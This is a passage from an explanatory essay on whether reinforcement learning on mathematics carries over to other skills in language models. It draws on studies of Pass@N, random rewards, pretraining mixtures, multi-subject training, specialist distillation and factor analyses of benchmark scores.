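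The most convincing example comes from the version of Qwen trained on mathematics and some programming. One problem asks for the sum of the differences between every pair in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. Checking every pair takes about five billion steps, but a program that sorts the list first can finish quickly. The base model solved this problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL it failed every time, because all of its programs were too slow. This drop is far too large to be chance, and it fits the idea that RL had made the model stop using a method it was capable of using. On another problem, about switching on lamps, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 74 after RL.

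The theory's weakness is that nobody has used it to predict such a result in advance. Cheng and colleagues do not measure the overlap between real problems, so they can explain a gain by saying that RL favoured the right strategy and a loss by saying it favoured the wrong one. The equation also assumes that the network's internal description of each problem stays fixed during training and that the training problems do not overlap with one another. Neither assumption holds for a real model, although Cheng and colleagues say they can relax the second somewhat. A proper test would estimate overlaps and strategies from the base model and then predict, before training begins, which skills will improve.

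### Many attempts at the same problem

If RL only changes how often a model uses its existing strategies, the base model should also be able to solve the same problems, given enough attempts. Researchers test this with Pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

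1 − (1 − p)^N.

A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts hardly affects Pass@1, but the model has a 64 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) did better than their base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but worse when given many. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the RL models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had not taught the models new ways to reason, whereas training them to imitate a stronger model could. By contrast, *ProRL* (2025) reported that longer RL training widened the range of problems a model could solve.

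Cheng and colleagues found both effects. The table shows the percentage of problems solved before and after RL on mathematics. BoxNet is a task from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning tasks whose answers can be checked automatically.

| Test | Qwen, 1 attempt | Qwen, 1,024 attempts | Gemma, 1 attempt | Gemma, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
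| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

With 1,024 attempts, RL lowered the score in seven of the twelve comparisons and raised it in five. The largest changes by far were the gains on BoxNet, where both base models rarely succeeded. This agrees with *ProRL*, which found that RL helps most where the base model is weak.

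Training can lower a model's score with one attempt and raise its score with 1,024, as happened with Gemma on BoxNet. On a test with two problems, a model that always solves one and never solves the other scores 50 per cent however many attempts it gets. If training changes its chances to 70 per cent and 1 per cent per attempt, it scores about 36 per cent with one attempt and almost 100 per cent with 1,024. Pass@1 depends on the average chance of success, while Pass@1,024 depends mostly on whether the model has at least a small chance of solving the hardest problems.

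The smaller differences in the table are weak evidence. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two questions. In 1,024 attempts, the base model solved one of them three times and the other once, while the RL model never solved either. Qwen's rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two questions. Cheng and colleagues calculate that differences this small could easily be due to chance.

Lucky guesses can also raise scores when a model gets many attempts. GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice, so a model that guesses at random will almost certainly hit the right answer to every question in 1,024 attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would get about 64 per cent of them in the same number of attempts. Models do not guess uniformly at random, but a base model's high score could still include many correct answers reached by bad reasoning. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study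 which found that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

Even a reliable gain in Pass@1,024 would not settle whether RL teaches new skills. Cheng and colleagues prove that RL can widen or narrow the range of problems a model solves in a fixed number of attempts, even if it changes only the probabilities of strategies the model already has. For example, if RL raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, the improvement will look like a new ability in this test.

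The distinction may matter less to users than to theorists, since a person who asks a question once gets little benefit from a model that answers it correctly once in a thousand attempts. It matters more for predicting transfer, because RL can bring out a skill in a subject only if the model already has it, and models differ in what they learned during pretraining.

### Random and incorrect rewards

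Some evidence that RL brings out existing skills comes from experiments in which the reward contained no useful information. In 2025 Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

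*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with the same settings. Random rewards and rewards for incorrect answers both raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but neither helped Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, already trained to follow instructions, gained very little. The base model's score also dropped sharply when the researchers put the questions in the official chat format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to answer in a suitable way.

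Researchers disagree about why random rewards have an overall effect. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning they should have none, because a random reward is as likely to raise an answer's probability as to lower it.

One proposed cause of the gains from random rewards is clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. Shao and colleagues argued that clipping makes a model more likely to do what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes writing code as part of its reasoning, which works well on MATH-500. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) compares training with random rewards to methods that can improve reasoning just by making a model more confident in its usual answers. But other researchers calculate that clipping has too small an effect to explain the gains, and they also report gains in some models outside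 the Qwen family. They think the strength of the starting model matters more.

Contamination is another possible cause. When shown the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent from memory, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8 per cent. RL might then make the model more likely to recall memorised answers. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, which showed no such sign of memorisation. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned to present its answers better.

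These studies are hard to reconcile because their methods differ. *Exploration vs Exploitation* points out that one of them used different training problems from the original experiment, one-fifth of its learning rate, and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, although the model can handle 4,096. The cause therefore remains uncertain, and more than one explanation could be right.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can almost do already. The researchers gave two versions of OLMo-2 identical answers and identical random rewards, and one version changed more than the other. When they replaced the questions with meaningless strings of tokens in another test, the results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers conclude that a prompt can elicit useful behaviour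 and that random updates can then make it more common, if the starting model is already capable of it.

Many of the experiments on transfer also used Qwen models. If a model can gain 21 points in mathematics without learning which answers are correct, some of its gains in programming or conversation after training on mathematics may not require mathematical learning either. Yin and colleagues found that training on chat requests improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, which supports this possibility. Huan and colleagues could test it by repeating their RL run with random rewards. Any gain in programming that remained would not be evidence that mathematical skill had carried over.

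### Tasks absent from pretraining

The explanations lead to different predictions for a task that was not in a model's pretraining data. Suppose someone invents a board game after pretraining ends, and researchers test the model on it before and after RL on mathematics.

If the main benefit of RL is that it changes the model very little, the model should keep general skills that help with the game, such as reading the rules, but there is no particular reason to expect it to play better. Under the strategy theory, its play could improve or get worse. For example, a habit of checking every case might help in a small game but waste time in a large one. RL on mathematics could not supply a strategy that the model lacked.

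If RL brings out existing skills, any improvement should come from skills the model can already combine to play the game, and random rewards might produce some of the same gain. If RL can teach new skills, as *ProRL* suggests, the trained model might win games that the base model could not win however many times it tried.

Of these experiments, the one on BoxNet comes closest to such a test, but Qwen's base model already solved 34 per cent of the problems at least once, so it had some of the necessary skill. One AIME 2025 question, about the area of a region, is more suggestive, because the base model failed in all 1,024 attempts and the RL model succeeded 24 times. The base model's true chance of success could still be as high as 0.29 per cent, so RL seems to have made success several times more likely, but perhaps not from a starting chance of zero. The question also came from a familiar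 kind of competition, so the pretraining data very probably included related problems.

Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. tested forgetting on established benchmarks, which provide little evidence about unfamiliar tasks. A better experiment would need a model with searchable pretraining text, so that researchers could confirm that a task is absent from it. They could then compare RL with correct rewards to RL with random rewards, and check the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

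## Training one model on mathematics and other subjects together

Some developers of open models publish what their pretraining text contains. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists the shares of mathematics and code for three open models. In the first stage of pretraining, mathematics made up 3.0 per cent of the text for SmolLM3, 3.4 per cent for OLMo 3 and 1.3 per cent for Marin, while code made up between 6 and 12 per cent. Developers can raise these shares later. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes a second stage with more mathematics and code, plus a separate supply of reasoning data.

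A general-purpose model is trained on a good deal of mathematics, along with other subjects, before any RL begins. Developers have to decide how much mathematics to include, in what order to present the material, and whether other subjects need separate training. Their decisions are indirect evidence about transfer, and several teams have also run experiments on these questions.

### Mathematics in pretraining

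In *DeepSeekMath*, an early and influential study from DeepSeek, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a programming model with 7 billion parameters shortly before the end of its pretraining and trained it on another 500 billion tokens. Of these, 56 per cent came from web pages about mathematics, 10 per cent from research papers and 4 per cent from mathematical code. The remaining 30 per cent was ordinary code and general text.

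The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rose from 42.9 to 54.9 per cent, but the programming model reached 49.1 per cent just by finishing its own training schedule, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 6 points. The mathematical model scored 59.5 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 tasks that mostly need several steps of reasoning, compared with 55.2 per cent for the finished programming model. Shao, Wang and colleagues concluded that training on mathematics had improved general reasoning. On programming tests, the mathematical model scored slightly lower than the finished programming model on HumanEval and 8 points lower on MBPP.

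The team also ran a more controlled comparison, training a general 1.3-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens of general text or code, 150 billion tokens of mathematics, or a combination. All scores are percentages.

| Further training | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 24.5 | 28.1 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| General text | 2.9 | 25.9 | 27.7 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
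| Mathematics | 20.5 | 32.3 | 32.5 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Code | 5.9 | 25.0 | 31.5 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 36.2 | 35.3 | 12.2 | 17.0 |
| Code and mathematics, mixed | 17.6 | 33.5 | 35.6 | 29.3 | 39.4 |

Training on mathematics raised the MMLU score by about 8 points, while training on a much larger quantity of general text raised it by little more than one. This is good evidence of some benefit beyond school word problems. But MMLU includes questions on mathematics and science, and Shao, Wang and colleagues count its technical subjects among their mathematics benchmarks, so part of the gain is in mathematics itself. The starting score was also no better than guessing among four options.

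Training on mathematics did not improve programming. When it followed training on code, it cut the HumanEval score from 25.0 to 12.2 per cent, the model's score before either kind of training. Training on both subjects in one run avoided this loss but lowered the GSM8K score by a few points.

The kind of mathematical text matters too. Training the small model on a collection of mostly research papers did not notably improve its mathematics, let alone anything else. More recently, *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30 per cent of the pretraining data and measured the effect on a range of tasks. Families of tasks ranked in a different order by how well models learned them than by how much they helped with programming. The paper advises developers who want a good programming model to keep code dominant in the mixture.

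### What pretraining does for later RL

Pretraining also affects how much a model gains from RL. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, where they could control everything a model had read. They pretrained models of up to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their results fit the formula

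R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the share of puzzles solved in one attempt after RL with computing power C. f(L) is the expected score at a reference amount, C_ref, and depends only on L, the model's error in predicting moves at the end of pretraining. g is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in C. It depends on the model's size N and, more strongly, on the number of pretraining tokens T. So a model pretrained on more chess starts RL at a higher level and improves faster.

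Shen and colleagues then repeated the experiment in mathematics. They saved 14 versions of a 1-billion-parameter language model at points between 10 and 200 billion tokens into pretraining, with 70 per cent of the tokens coming from mathematical web pages. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL. The versions with more pretraining again scored higher and improved faster.

This last experiment suggests that RL may work much better in some subjects than in others because models have read more about them. All its tests were mathematical, though, so it does not show whether reading mathematics helps RL in another subject. *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026) found, using a very small model, that worked solutions helped most when they made up about a fifth of a mathematical mixture, and that saving them for late in pretraining had no benefit.

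### Reinforcement learning in six subjects

If pretraining prepares a model unevenly, RL on one subject should help some subjects more than others. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tested this with a collection of problems called GURU. It covers six subjects:

- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic, such as working out an arrangement from a list of clues
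- simulation, which means predicting what a short program will output, or what input it received, without running it
- tables, which means answering questions about tabulated data.

The researchers took 3,000 problems from each subject and trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, either on a single subject or on all 18,000 problems together. They continued training until scores levelled off, so that the comparison would not mainly reflect how well the models had learned the answer format.

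Mathematics, programming and science gained substantially from training on other subjects. Logic, simulation and tables improved mainly with their own data, although training on other subjects modestly improved the larger model's performance on tables. Training on programming problems helped little with simulation, which is surprising because simulation consists entirely of reasoning about programs.

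Cheng, Hao and colleagues suspect that pretraining explains the division, because models read far more about mathematics, code and science than about logic puzzles. But difficulty could explain part of it. Within mathematics, training on other subjects helped much more on the relatively easy MATH-500 than on AIME 2024, and within programming, it helped more on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench. The tests that gained least, including the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, had the lowest starting scores. A model may need specific practice to do well on a hard test, however much it has read about the subject.

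The choice of mathematics problems also affected performance in other subjects. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model either on mathematics of mixed difficulty or on a selection of mostly harder problems. The harder set gave better results in mathematics, including a 5.9-point advantage on AIME 2024, but its HumanEval score was 73.1 per cent, compared with 82.3 for the mixed set. Choosing problems only to raise mathematics scores can therefore reduce the benefit to other subjects.

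Training on all six subjects together generally worked as well as training on one, and sometimes better. The mixed run had six times as many problems in total, but the same number from each subject as the single-subject runs, so adding the other five subjects did no obvious harm. The team then trained two models on the full collection of 92,000 problems, about 59 per cent of them mathematical.

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B started from the same base model as the more broadly trained GURU-32B, but its developers concentrated on mathematics. It scored higher than GURU-32B on AIME 2024 (47.5 per cent against 34.9), MATH-500 (89.8 against 86.0) and even graduate-level science (55.7 against 50.6). But on Zebra Puzzle, a logic test, it scored 0.5 per cent against GURU-32B's 45.2. The two teams used different data and training, so this is not a controlled experiment. Still, the size of the gap suggests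 that strong mathematical skill does not bring strong logical deduction, at least of the kind this test requires.

### Logic, mathematics and the order of training

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found an even sharper contrast. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with RL on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time, out of four, and tested each trained model on all four. Their logic problems are all of one type, knights and knaves, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". If B were a knight, A would be one too, but then A's statement would be false. So B is a knave, which makes A's statement true and A a knight. The puzzle set has 36 types of task.

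The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. The top row shows the range at the first training step.

| Trained on | MATH-500 | GPQA (science) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 36–42 | 8–11 | 20–22 | 2–3 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 19.6 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Science | 62.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 3.9 |
| Logic | 60.6 | 21.5 | 97.7 | 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 58.4 | 29.2 | 32.9 | 29.0 |

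Training on any of the subjects raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. Logic practice raised the MATH-500 score almost as much as mathematics practice did. There was very little transfer in the other direction. Mathematics practice raised the logic score by 9 points, compared with 77 for logic practice.

Yang and colleagues offer the same explanation as Cheng, Hao and colleagues. The base model's training data probably contained a lot of mathematics, a moderate amount of science and few logic puzzles. If RL mostly brings out existing skills, almost any training would help with mathematics but not with knights-and-knaves puzzles. Yang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and say their experiments do not separate it from other causes, such as shared knowledge between subjects or the way RL adjusts the model.

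I think the pretraining explanation is plausible, but these scores exaggerate the contrast. Yin and colleagues measured the same base model at 71.6 per cent on MATH-500 without further training, higher than all four trained models in the table. Prompts and scoring must differ between the two studies, and much of the rise from about 40 per cent may come from learning to present an answer properly. GPQA has four options per question, so random guessing would earn 25 per cent. The model trained on mathematics scored below that, which suggests many of its replies were still unusable.

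The logic test has the opposite problem because every question follows one template, so 5,000 practice problems prepare a model for it unusually well. A model that practised on a wide range of logic problems would probably not have scored 97.7 per cent on a similarly wide test. The puzzle results may be more typical, and there too only practice on puzzles made much difference.

Yang and colleagues also trained models on two or three subjects in sequence. The results below come from a second set of tests and are not comparable with those above. On this second set, the single-subject models scored 82.8 per cent in mathematics and 88.1 per cent in logic.

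| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject alone (three models) | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Mathematics, then science, then logic | 82.8 | 38.0 | 75.9 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

Training on only two subjects, mathematics and then science, gave scores of 83.3 per cent in mathematics and 40.8 per cent in science. The reverse order gave 77.8 and 25.4 per cent, which put science back at the level of guessing. Mathematics training can therefore help with science or erase what a model has just learned about it, depending on which subject comes first.

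Forgetting explains why science scores fall when mathematics training follows science training, but not why logic scores were lowest when logic came last, with no later training to cause forgetting. Perhaps the earlier training had narrowed the range of approaches the model used, so it produced fewer good attempts at logic problems for RL to reward. That would fit the narrowing that other researchers have seen after RL on mathematics, but Yang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

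Training on the subjects together gave the best average score, although the best sequences gave slightly higher scores in mathematics. These results come from one fairly small model, so the exact ranking of the sequences may not hold elsewhere. But DeepSeek's 1.3-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern in pretraining. It lost its programming skill when trained on mathematics after code, but kept it when trained on a mixture of the two.

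### Training specialists and merging them

Several developers instead train a separate specialist model for each subject and then teach a single model to imitate all of them. DeepSeek took a step in this direction with V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes distilling reasoning from a model in the company's R1 series into this general-purpose model. DeepSeek's newer method uses many teacher models.

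*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the process. For each subject, DeepSeek fine-tunes the base model on high-quality examples from that subject, then applies RL with GRPO, using rewards designed for the subject. The report's examples of subjects are mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following, but there are others, since *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports more than ten teachers. The survey also describes related methods in MiMo-V2-Flash, Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2.

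The merging step is called on-policy distillation. The student model writes its own answer to a prompt, and the specialist for that subject then judges it token by token. In the version that Tencent uses for its Yuanbao search assistant, each token y gets the score

ln(π_teacher(y) / π_student(y)),

where π is the probability that each model gave to that token at that point in the answer. Suppose the student wrote a token to which it had given a probability of 0.5, and the mathematics teacher would have given it 0.1. The score is ln(0.1/0.5), or about −1.6, so training makes the token less likely. If the student had given a token 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the score would be about +1.1 and the token would become more likely. Averaged over the student's own answers, this reduces the KL divergence of the student from the teacher.

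DeepSeek's version compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, not only the one the student chose, which gives a more exact signal. In both versions, the teacher scores thousands of tokens in an answer, whereas a verifier gives one score at the end. The student also learns from text it generated, which other experiments have linked to less forgetting.

Tencent's report, *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026), describes the four specialists in more detail. They cover mathematics, coding, logical reasoning and science. Each trains first on problems of intermediate difficulty, then on harder ones along with a few easy ones to prevent losses.

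Tencent built these specialists to repair general skills that search training had weakened. It had used RL to train a model to plan searches, read the results and search again. On a smaller version of the model, the company found that this improved searching but lowered most general scores, particularly in mathematics, science and logical reasoning, even though planning a search also takes several steps of reasoning. The second stage of training therefore mixes search practice with training from the four specialists.

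The specialists' training data include public benchmarks such as GPQA, LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI, so a high score on one of these would be poor evidence that skill had transferred from another subject.

### Why developers train subjects separately

Training ten specialists is expensive, and a developer could skip most of that work if practice in mathematics made a model equally good at coding and logic. These methods are therefore some evidence that experienced developers do not expect transfer from mathematics to be enough. The experiments on logic support this view, as does *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026), which reports that models fine-tuned on either mathematics or programming failed on tests of the other.

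A subject can need its own data without needing its own model, which weakens this argument. In the experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, one training run on a mixture of subjects did about as well as separate runs. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the mixed run did better in science and logic. If mixing works this well, developers who train specialist models must have reasons other than a lack of transfer.

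One reason to train each subject in a separate run is convenience. Each team can choose the rewards and settings that suit its subject, and a developer can replace a weak coding specialist without repeating the mathematics training. The developer also doesn't have to decide which subject to train first.

Developers may also train specialist models to gain the last few points on a benchmark. Open-Reasoner-Zero's lead of almost 13 points on AIME 2024 shows how much concentrating on mathematics might raise scores on a hard test. A developer could get most of a model's coding ability from general training and transfer, and still train a coding specialist because customers compare models by small differences at the top of a leaderboard.

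The specialists are also less separate than their names suggest. DeepSeek's all start from the same base model, which was already trained on text about every subject. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) found that a student model's mathematics generally improved when it learned from a teacher model using only coding or science prompts. Even prompts about following instructions could transfer mathematical skill. The choice of teacher mattered more than the subject of the prompts. The teacher already had the mathematical skill, so this is not evidence that coding practice teaches mathematics. But it does mean that we can tell little about how separate the skills are inside a model from the fact that the subjects were trained separately.

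A developer could get much better evidence from the specialists themselves by measuring how far RL on mathematics moves the mathematics specialist towards the level of the other specialists in their own subjects. If it closed most of the gap to the coding specialist on coding tests, separate training would look like a convenience or a way to gain the last few points. If it closed almost none of the gap, coding would need its own training even in a model far larger than those in the published experiments.

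## Whether mathematics scores predict scores in other fields

A training experiment compares one model before and after a change. Comparing many finished models answers a different question, which is whether those that do well in mathematics also tend to do well elsewhere. On the whole they do. Epoch AI took pairs of benchmarks and checked how similarly each pair ranked the models that had taken both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. It was 0.68 for tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 for tests from the same category. (One passage of Epoch AI's description swaps these two figures, so not much should rest on the gap between them.)

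### How a table of scores becomes one factor

Researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They put the columns on a common scale, so that a benchmark on which every model scores between 80 and 90 counts as much as one with scores from 0 to 100. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models. If models differ mainly in overall strength, every weight is positive and this first component acts as an overall score. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most while staying uncorrelated with the first. It might add coding scores and subtract mathematics scores. Factor analysis is similar but separates out the variation specific to each benchmark. A benchmark's loading shows how closely its scores follow a factor.

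Studies usually report how much of the variation the first component accounts for. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, its share is

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k.

The formula gives 50 per cent for two unrelated benchmarks and 8 per cent for twelve, so a high percentage alone does not show that benchmarks are related. Researchers therefore compare each component with those they get from random tables of the same shape.

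*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used scores published in July 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. The data covered 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two effort settings as two, and 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Across those 96, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4 per cent of the variation, close to the 81 per cent that the formula gives. No other component was larger than expected by chance. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, and the rest cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The result is evidence for a common factor, but it provides little evidence of how closely mathematics follows that factor, because mathematics is not one of these categories.

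An older analysis, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), does include mathematics. It found a general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation in scores, in data that Zhu describes as 591 models and twelve tests. The combined mathematics score had the highest loading on this factor, 0.96, so the factor accounted for about 92 per cent of the differences in the models' mathematics scores. Among those models, a mathematics score was almost as good a measure of the general factor as an overall score.

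Most other studies also find that one factor dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) summarised the scores of 77 base models with a few components, so much of the pattern exists before any RL. The main exception is *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), which found three factors among 29 models: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together they accounted for 82 per cent of the variation, but the largest accounted for only 33 per cent. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements partly to the choice of tests, which may not cover the full range of abilities. The results also depend a good deal on the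 rule for deciding which factors to keep.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes from the start that one number per model is enough. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) and resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

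1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b))).

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, a model at 160 should score 73 per cent and a model at 140 should score 27 per cent. A program chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. Because each benchmark has its own difficulty, the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

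Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after Google released Gemini 3, reports that a single number per model fits scores across 39 benchmarks very well. One number could not fit both mathematics and coding scores if the two skills had little to do with each other. The post also describes a principal component analysis of the newer benchmarks, in which the first component captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar. A mock version of the AIME mathematics exam had a weight of 0.28, and the coding test Aider polyglot had 0.29. The lowest of the twelve weights listed was 0.19, for FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems.

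The second component was only just larger than chance would produce. It gave positive weights to tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and to FrontierMath Tier 4. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". At the time, Anthropic was focusing on coding agents, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

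Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, the Math ECI keeps the benchmark difficulties from the general index but estimates a model's capability from its mathematics scores alone. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, but less well in other fields. Because the general index includes the mathematics tests, the model's capability outside mathematics must be somewhat below 155. These indices can show that one family of models is unusually good at mathematics, but not whether mathematics has improved faster than other fields, because the method makes every index rise at the same overall pace.

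### Two skills that share only computing power

Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that "general intelligence" in psychology describes these correlations, not simply the number of abilities. The term does not explain why the correlations exist, and an invented example shows how they can arise among AI models without any transfer.

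Four developers each build a small, a medium and a large model, and test them on mathematics and Icelandic translation. Each step up in computing power adds 20 points to both scores. Developers C and D also collect extra mathematics problems, which add 10 points in mathematics and nothing in Icelandic. Developers B and D collect extra Icelandic texts, which add 10 points in Icelandic and nothing in mathematics. The table gives each model's mathematics score, then its Icelandic score.

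| Computing power | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
| Medium | 35, 35 | 35, 45 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 |
| Large | 55, 55 | 55, 65 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 |

Across all twelve models, the correlation between skill in mathematics and skill in Icelandic is 0.91, and the first principal component accounts for 96 per cent of the variation. But among models of the same size the correlation is exactly zero, and training a model on more mathematics does not improve its Icelandic.

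Real models differ in many ways besides computing power, but several of these differences tend to raise scores across subjects. Newer models tend to be larger, to be trained on more text and to have had more RL in every subject that developers care about. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to show higher correlations for this reason. One such benchmark includes models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and the newer of those two would score higher on almost any test.

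Zhu tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the value predicted from the model's release date. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor. After the adjustment, that factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. The size of this 14.9-point drop is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. When Zhu counted each model only once, regardless of its effort settings, the drop was 24 points.

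Zhu also predicted each of the four work benchmarks from the other eleven. A model's average on those eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the predicted score, and using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81 per cent. But release date and scale alone accounted for 46 per cent, so much of the apparent link between benchmarks reflects how recent and how large the model is.

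A correlation that remains after adjusting for release date does not prove transfer either. Two models released in the same month can differ in budget, data quality and the skill of the people who trained them, and any of these could raise every score. The adjustment may also remove too much, since transfer from mathematics could be one reason newer models do better.

Epoch AI describes two extreme possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things. The table of scores would look much the same in either world. Claudiness and the money that developers spend on specialised training data are both weak evidence for the contingent world. A better test would be to check whether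 scores still followed the common factor on an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual that developers had not prepared for. Outsiders would find this hard to arrange because they don't know what the models saw in training.

### Profiles of recent models

Differences between fields are easier to see when the models come from the same few months. The scores in the next table are from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026. Astra and Sol are OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other three are Anthropic's Claude models. All figures are percentages, and a dash means that OpenAI listed no score.

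| Test | Astra | Sol | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 73.2 |
| Coding: Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Coding: DeepSWE | 74.1 | 72.7 | 67.4 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| Coding: FrontierCode (Main) | 53.3 | 47.5 | 50.9 | 53.5 | 53.4 |
| Computer use: OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6 | 65.7 | – | – | 70.2 |
| Scientific work: Terminal-Bench Science | 64.6 | 22.4 | 52.6 | 21.4 | 30.0 |
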